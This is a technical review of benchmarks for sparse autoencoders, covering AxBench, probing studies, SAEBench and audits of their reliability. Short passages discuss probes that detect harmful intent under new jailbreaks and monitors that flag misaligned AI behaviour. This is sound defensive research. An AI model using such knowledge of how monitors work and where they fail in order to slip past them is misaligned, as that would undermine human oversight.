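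*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that one SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had wrongly described it as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Changing the selection rule makes the gap between the SAE and DiffMean, the simplest supervised method, about ten times smaller. But the new rule needs labelled texts, which gives up the SAE's main advantage. Someone who already has 144 labelled texts can compute DiffMean from them and score 0.025 higher.

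### What word counts can do

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text and learns a weight for each one. It ignores word order and never uses the language model's activations, yet it scores about the same as SAE-A and only 0.028 below DiffMean.

This suggests that the synthetic texts carry surface cues. A model that has to mention rental services in an answer tends to write "lease", "hire" and "deposit", even if it avoids the words in the label. Most negative examples for code concepts are not about code, so a classifier can also score well on those concepts by recognising code of any kind.

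Word counts get an AUROC of 0.914 with no access to the model, which limits what the other scores can show. DiffMean's 0.942, for example, is weak evidence that it has found anything in the model deeper than a concept's typical vocabulary. The strong result for word counts isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, because words are good evidence of what a text is about and many of the labels describe little more than a word.

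To make such shortcuts less useful, AxBench includes hard negatives, which are texts that use a word connected with the concept in another sense. For baseball, a hard negative might describe a bat hanging in a cave. A classifier that relies on the word "bat" would wrongly give this text a high score.

The effect of hard negatives depends on how many there are. AUROC is an average over pairs of texts, so if a share *s* of the negatives is hard,

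AUROC = (1 − *s*) × AUROC(easy) + *s* × AUROC(hard)

A detector that scores 0.99 against easy negatives and 0.70 against hard ones scores 0.96 overall if 10% of the negatives are hard, and 0.85 if half of them are. Reporting the easy and hard scores separately would show whether DiffMean's small lead over word counts comes from the hard negatives, where meaning matters. If it did, the lead on those cases would be larger than the overall 0.028.

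### From token scores to a passage score

A detector gives each token a score, but AUROC needs one score per text. Combining the token scores is called pooling, and the two most common rules are to take the maximum or the mean. They can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. Suppose a baseball detector reads two passages of five tokens each:

| Passage | Token scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
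| A: mentions baseball once | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| B: about cricket throughout | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

The maximum token score correctly ranks A first. The mean ranks B first, because A's four low-scoring tokens pull down its average despite the one clear mention. The mean works better for a concept such as a polite tone, which shows faintly in every token, because a single stray token can give a rude text the highest maximum.

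The choice of rule may also favour some methods over others. For a linear detector *w*, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, since mean(*h*·*w*) = mean(*h*)·*w*. That suits DiffMean, which computes its direction from averages. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so taking the maximum seems more natural for it.

In the March 2025 revision of the *AxBench* paper, Wu and colleagues define the passage score as a maximum over tokens in their method but describe a mean in their results. They seem more likely to have used the maximum, because SAE-A picks its feature by the highest activation in each text. Reproducing the numbers would require checking the scoring code, and running both rules would show whether the discrepancy matters.

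The choice between maximum and mean pooling can matter in related tasks. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares them for hallucination detection, in which a classifier uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is false. With raw activations, maximum pooling scored below mean pooling in nine of twelve settings. When a small network first transformed each token's activation into learned features, maximum pooling scored higher in all twelve. For Llama-3.3-70B on a set of trivia questions, the learned features raised maximum pooling's score from 0.880 to 0.937, while mean pooling's score barely changed (0.913 and 0.911).

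Maximum pooling of raw activations takes the maximum across tokens separately for each of the thousands of numbers in the activation vector. The result mixes values from different tokens, and few of those numbers mean anything alone. An SAE turns each token's activation into features before pooling, so a study that applies maximum pooling to both SAE features and raw activations gives the SAE an advantage, even though it looks fair because it treats both methods the same way.

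*SuperActivators* (2025) also supports looking at the strongest tokens. It finds that the reliable part of a concept's signal is in the very highest token scores, and reports a detection F1 up to 0.14 higher than with standard baselines, though the typical gain is smaller.

*PoolBench* (2026) isolates the effect of pooling more cleanly by comparing 18 effective pooling rules while keeping DiffMean, the texts and the layer selection fixed. It uses passages of 300 to 500 tokens, with 700 training texts per class, and is designed to detect differences of at least 0.05 AUROC. AxBench's top six methods, from DiffMean to bag-of-words, differ by only 0.028, so a pooling effect too small for *PoolBench* to detect could still reorder them.

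### AUROC, F1 and rare concepts

Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that are flagged).

F1 also depends on how common the concept is. For example, a detector might flag 90% of the texts with the concept and 10% of the texts without it. On 100 texts of each kind, it makes 90 correct and 10 false detections, and its F1 is 0.90. On 100 texts with the concept and 10,000 without it, the false detections rise to 1,000 and F1 falls to 0.15, while AUROC stays the same.

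Wu and colleagues calculate F1 on balanced texts and again with about 1% positives. Their code for *AxBench* does this by adding negatives until there are 100 for every positive, to imitate real text, where most concepts are rare. A ranking from balanced texts need not survive that change, as two invented detectors show:

| Detector | AUROC | Best F1, balanced | Best F1, 100 negatives per positive |
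|---|---|---|---|
| A: ranks 80% of positives above every negative and the rest at random | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B: ranks every positive above 92% of negatives but below the other 8% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Detector B scores higher on AUROC and balanced F1, but someone searching a large collection for a rare concept would much prefer A. An SAE feature that misses many texts containing the concept but seldom activates on texts without it is more like A, so AUROC may understate its usefulness for such searches.

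People who build monitors for AI systems know this problem. *PSA*, a post about classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour, recommends reporting the share of true cases caught at false alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. AxBench's balanced test is too small to do this for a single concept, because it has roughly 36 negatives and one false alarm is already a rate of 2.8%. The version with 100 times as many negatives is large enough for all three rates.

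### Probes on 113 datasets

AxBench tests single features on texts that a language model wrote for the benchmark. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs under conditions that should suit SAEs better, with real datasets, labels for every method and many features per task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, a sentence is grammatical or an athlete plays basketball. Most of their experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

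Their SAE probe finds the *k* features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, with *k* set to 16 or 128. It then trains logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those features alone. The baselines, which use the original activations, are logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings for each baseline and chose among them using validation data.

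They thought an SAE might help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. A probe that starts from a few meaningful features is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data than one that starts from thousands of raw activation values.

To test this, they compared two toolkits, one with only the baselines and one with the baselines plus SAE probes. For each task, they selected the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. This "quiver of arrows" approach, as they call it, measures what someone would gain by adding SAEs to the methods they already have. It also avoids the inflated score that comes from picking the best of many SAEs on the test data.

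With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered average test performance. An SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks. An extra option can lower test performance because a probe sometimes scores best on validation data by luck. Adding SAE probes didn't help in the harder conditions either.

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
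| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain |
| Changed test texts | Eight tasks, such as translated prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

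The last two rows use a direct comparison because validation data with wrong labels, or from a different distribution, isn't reliable for picking the best method.

One of the changed tasks is to recognise the phrase "living room". An SAE feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It detected something closer to an English expression than to the concept its label suggested.

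In the toolkit comparison, an SAE probe that exactly matched the best baseline on every task would look useless because it would add nothing. The result therefore shows that SAEs don't improve on existing probes, but they could still be nearly as good. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so the comparison is an imperfect test of whether an SAE has found them.

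### Apparent gains and stronger baselines

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperform ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't reproduce this and identified pooling as a plausible reason. The Anthropic probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens, while most of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113-dataset study used only the last token. The Anthropic baseline took the maximum of each raw activation dimension, which works poorly.

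Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a better baseline that uses all the tokens. It calculates

Σₜ softmaxₜ(*h*ₜ·*q*) × (*h*ₜ·*v*)

where *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. The learned vector *v* scores each token for the concept, and *q* decides how much weight the token gets. (Softmax turns the values *h*ₜ·*q* into positive weights that add up to 1.) If *q* is zero, this is the mean of the token scores. If *q* is a large multiple of *v*, it is close to their maximum. The training data can thus choose a pooling rule that suits the task.

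| SAE probes | Baselines | Share of datasets where SAEs win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or learned pooling | 8.7% |

More than half of the SAE wins in the middle row disappear when the baseline can also use all the tokens. Someone who saw only that row could conclude that SAEs have a useful niche. The percentages are probably based on small counts. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but the three figures match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The direction of the change is convincing because it has a clear cause, but its size depends on only a few datasets.

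Two apparent successes in finding faulty data also looked weaker when compared with a baseline. One was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature seemed to disagree with the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical. By majority vote, three language models judged 25% of the labels on 1,000 sentences to be wrong. But logistic regression also flagged such sentences. The SAE feature was still clearly more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

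The second dataset contains human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that mostly responds to punctuation separated them with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe on the last token could succeed without learning anything about style. Across 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, the logistic regression probe also gave its highest scores to punctuation, which revealed the same shortcut.

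A positive result from Gallifant and colleagues in 2025 has a similar weakness. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets after several modifications. One modification was to use all tokens, while the baselines used only one. Kantamneni and colleagues tried another, treating each feature as either on or off, and found no significant benefit.

### Harmful requests and later replies

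In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe built on a few SAE features to generalise better, because it should be less likely to rely on quirks of the jailbreaks in its training data.

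Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and these generalised worse than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE discarded information relevant to harmful intent. Better labels or a better selection rule can't recover that information, so this is a more serious problem than the one SAE-A solves in AxBench.

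The baseline was already close to perfect, so an SAE had little room to improve on it. The result is still evidence against using SAEs for this task. The test isn't fully independent of the 113-dataset study, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but the task and the type of test data differ enough for the agreement to be informative.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* draws a limited conclusion from the 113-dataset study. It leaves open that some future form of SAE might be more useful than other methods for understanding or monitoring models, but distinguishes that hope from the belief that current SAEs already are.

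The 2026 replies to AxBench have changed the findings on detection less than those on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's partial rebuttal concerns steering and leaves the detection scores as they were. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the detection score, but with a different kind of unsupervised dictionary, which divides activations into regions. It chooses one region per concept using SAE-A's selection rule and AxBench's scoring procedure. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B it scores 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A, and building the dictionary took about a thousand times fewer tokens than training the SAE.

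That is close to DiffMean's four-site average of 0.942, so an unsupervised dictionary can apparently detect these concepts almost as well as a supervised direction when labels are used to choose the entry. It is also only 0.023 above the average for counting words. A test with more hard negatives would better show whether the new dictionary detects meaning or vocabulary.

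## How stable are benchmarks that rank sparse autoencoders against each other?

AxBench and the probing studies compare SAEs with other methods. Researchers who design SAEs also need to know whether a new SAE is better than an older one. Two SAEs usually differ much less in performance than an SAE and a prompt do, so a noisy score can easily rank the two SAEs in the wrong order.

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) using SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations released in full in March 2025. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

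| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a feature predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a concept from one, two or five features |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one covers the case |
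| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few features damages the classifier for one concept but not for others |

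For SCR, the benchmark trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The benchmark then sets the *N* features most related to gender to zero and tests the classifier on balanced texts:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

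If removal raises accuracy from 65% to 77%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 12/30 = 0.40.

TPP starts with one classifier per concept, such as one for each of several professions. If removing *N* features for accountants lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 10 points and the others' by 2 points on average, the score is 0.08.

Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of features, and each set must reconstruct the activations on its own. At the usual levels of sparsity, they did best on several evaluations, including SCR and TPP, although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of some other designs. Karvonen and colleagues decided against a single combined score because the evaluations have different scales and noise levels, and any weighting would be arbitrary.

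Some results depended on how the SAEs were trained. In a first version from December 2024, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found little feature absorption in the oldest design, the ReLU SAE. After they improved its training, it had the most absorption of all the designs tested. They think the earlier result occurred because a large share of the features never activated.

### Scoring the same SAE twice

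*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's quality measures. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench, so the criticism comes from within SAE research. The audit leaves out AxBench because that benchmark tests steering in general.

In the first test, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE (about 65,000 features) five times, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise from the benchmark. The table includes sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of SAEBench's original five.

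| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
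| TPP, 10 removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be significant at the 5% level. If each score has standard deviation *s*, their difference has standard deviation *s*√2. The threshold is 2.78 × √2 × *s*, or 3.93*s*. The multiplier is 2.78 because *s* is estimated from only five runs; it would be 1.96 if *s* were known exactly.

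Suppose one SAE scores 0.174 on SCR with 10 features removed and a new design scores 0.195. The difference of 0.021 is below the threshold of 0.031, so one run of each can't show that the new design is better. With three runs of each SAE, the threshold falls to 2.27*s*, or 0.018, and the same difference would be significant. (Chanin gives 1.6*s* for three runs, but his own formula gives 2.27*s*.)

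For TPP with 10 features removed, the threshold is larger than the score, so you could not distinguish this SAE from one with the same noise and a true score of zero by running each once.

These thresholds apply to one planned comparison. Seven designs form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would differ significantly by chance.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR is probably too large to come from this kind of noise. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, and their main SCR results are for removing 20 features. At that setting the audited SAE scores 0.263, so a 30% margin would be about 0.08, more than twice the threshold of about 0.033.

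### Training the SAE again

Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each to measure how much a score changes when the same design is retrained, which reseeding the benchmark doesn't show. The variants differed only in how many nested sets each training step used. He then divided the variation in each score into three parts.

| Measure | Between variants | Between training runs | Between checkpoints of one run |
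|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| TPP, 10 removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

If each variant were trained only once, differences in their SCR scores would mostly reflect variation between training runs rather than between variants. On SCR and TPP with 10 features removed, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs.

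Chanin counts a share above 20% in the first column as reliable evidence of a difference between variants. Seven of the 34 scores exceed this limit, and four of those measure reconstruction or how many features ever activate. But he derived the limit by simulating noise in which retraining has no effect of its own. In an F-test that allows for such an effect, the difference between variants is still significant for sae-probes with five features (*F* ≈ 8), but not for RAVEL disentanglement (*F* ≈ 2.9, below the 4.1 needed at the 5% level).

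The benchmark's measures agree more on how to rank SAEs when the SAEs differ more. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for a second set of four SAEs, which varied in design and sparsity, but 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. The choice of measure therefore largely determined which Matryoshka variant looked best.

### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A benchmark can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs on them, each limited to 4,096 features, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The table gives the rank correlation between the closeness of this match and the benchmark scores.

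| Measure | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on rare features the SAEs had no room for | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

According to the audit, the standard number of features to remove is 10. At this setting, TPP is unrelated to SAE quality. TPP also tracks quality better on concepts the SAEs were not expected to learn, which is hard to reconcile with what it is supposed to measure.

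SCR scores correlate fairly well with SAE quality at the standard setting, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions. When 500 features are removed, better SAEs tend to score lower. This is probably because a good SAE represents gender with very few features, so most of the 500 carry other information that the classifier needs, while a poor SAE spreads gender over many features, so removing hundreds of them helps more.

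The correlation for SCR also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how the artificial activations were generated. He considers this more than sampling noise, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. The rank correlation between two unrelated sets of five scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the range is weak evidence of an effect beyond noise.

The third test followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens of text. SCR with 10 features removed fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens. That SAE's score fell by about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens used to fit the trend, three times the smallest reliable difference. TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more features were removed, but rose for all four when 10 were removed.

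None of the tested TPP settings works well. With 10 features removed, the score rises with training but is mostly noise and unrelated to autoencoder quality. Removing 500 features makes the score less noisy and correlated with quality, but it then falls as training continues.

A score can fall even when the measure works. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR often gets worse as SAEs get larger, and suggest this is because one broad feature splits into several narrow ones. If longer training has a similar effect, the lower score could correctly reflect that a concept now needs more features. But this doesn't explain why a perfect SAE would score below 11 imperfect ones, and Chanin's advice to avoid SCR and TPP for ranking similar SAEs seems sound.

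He found sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Its scores varied five to seven times as much between the four different SAEs as between checkpoints of one SAE. That ratio was between 3 and 4 for ordinary sparse probing, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and 14 for reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error is the most stable measure, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on another artificial dataset with 3,200 known directions. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

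### Controls with random parts

Another way to test a measure is to score an SAE known to be defective. Chanin made two such controls from a Gemma Scope SAE. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction. The other had random weights and about the same number of active features.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
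| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder, which supplies the steering directions, does not change their scores. An SAE that would steer towards the wrong concept every time can therefore score as well as the original on both measures, including on sae-probes, the most reliable benchmark in the audit. SCR clearly detects the shuffled decoder, even though it ranks working SAEs poorly. The drop in TPP is less certain because the original SAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.029.

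The controls also show the effective floor of each metric. In SAEBench's interpretability test, 10 of the 14 test passages are chosen at random, so a judge that always predicted that the feature was inactive would be right about 71% of the time, slightly above the random SAE's score. The original SAE's 0.790 is only about 0.08 above that baseline, whereas it would be 0.29 above a baseline of 0.50.

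Korznikov and colleagues used less extreme controls, which keep part of an SAE random and train the rest:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* can move each direction a little, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

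The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. The results for the frozen decoder and encoder use the better of two kinds of random starting values.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
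| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Half of the passages in this version of the test activate the feature, so always giving the same answer would score 0.50.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs, because they quote the best control for each measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but not on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder matches on RAVEL but not on probing. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The other comparisons may have been too imprecise to show a difference, because each SAE had only three runs.

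RAVEL scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, not zero. RAVEL averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores 0.05 above this baseline, and the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above it. At layer 19, the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51, so it means little that the controls score about the same.

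The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest control on RAVEL and interpretability, but it isn't really random, because it can still learn a good deal about a concept. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the soft-frozen SAE's RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681, still well above the fully frozen decoder's.

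The probing result casts more doubt on the benchmark. Guessing scores 0.50, so with one feature the frozen decoder, which learns no directions, gets 87% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own directions. It doesn't show that the directions are meaningless either, because a good SAE could get the same score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

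### SAEs of untrained models

A different control trains the whole SAE normally, but on the activations of an untrained language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the SAEs of untrained models scored about as well on automated interpretability and reconstruction as those of trained models.

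One plausible reason is that even an untrained model gives each word its own activation pattern. An SAE can find a feature for a single word, and "the word *river*" is an easy description to write and test. The score then reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

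Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing SAEs on a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability but much higher on most other measures, especially sparse probing and SCR, so the problem doesn't extend to the whole suite. They also note that their interpretability test differs from the one Heap and colleagues used.

TPP again gave the wrong order, scoring the SAEs of the untrained model higher. Karvonen and colleagues caution against treating this as a failure, because they designed most of the measures to compare SAEs of the same model. TPP depends on how much accuracy a classifier loses, and classifiers for the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. On the sparse probing tasks, for example, classifiers using the original activations reached 84% for the untrained model and 94% for the trained one. This is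 a fair objection to using TPP across models, but it doesn't explain why TPP also failed in the audit to rank SAEs trained on the same activations.
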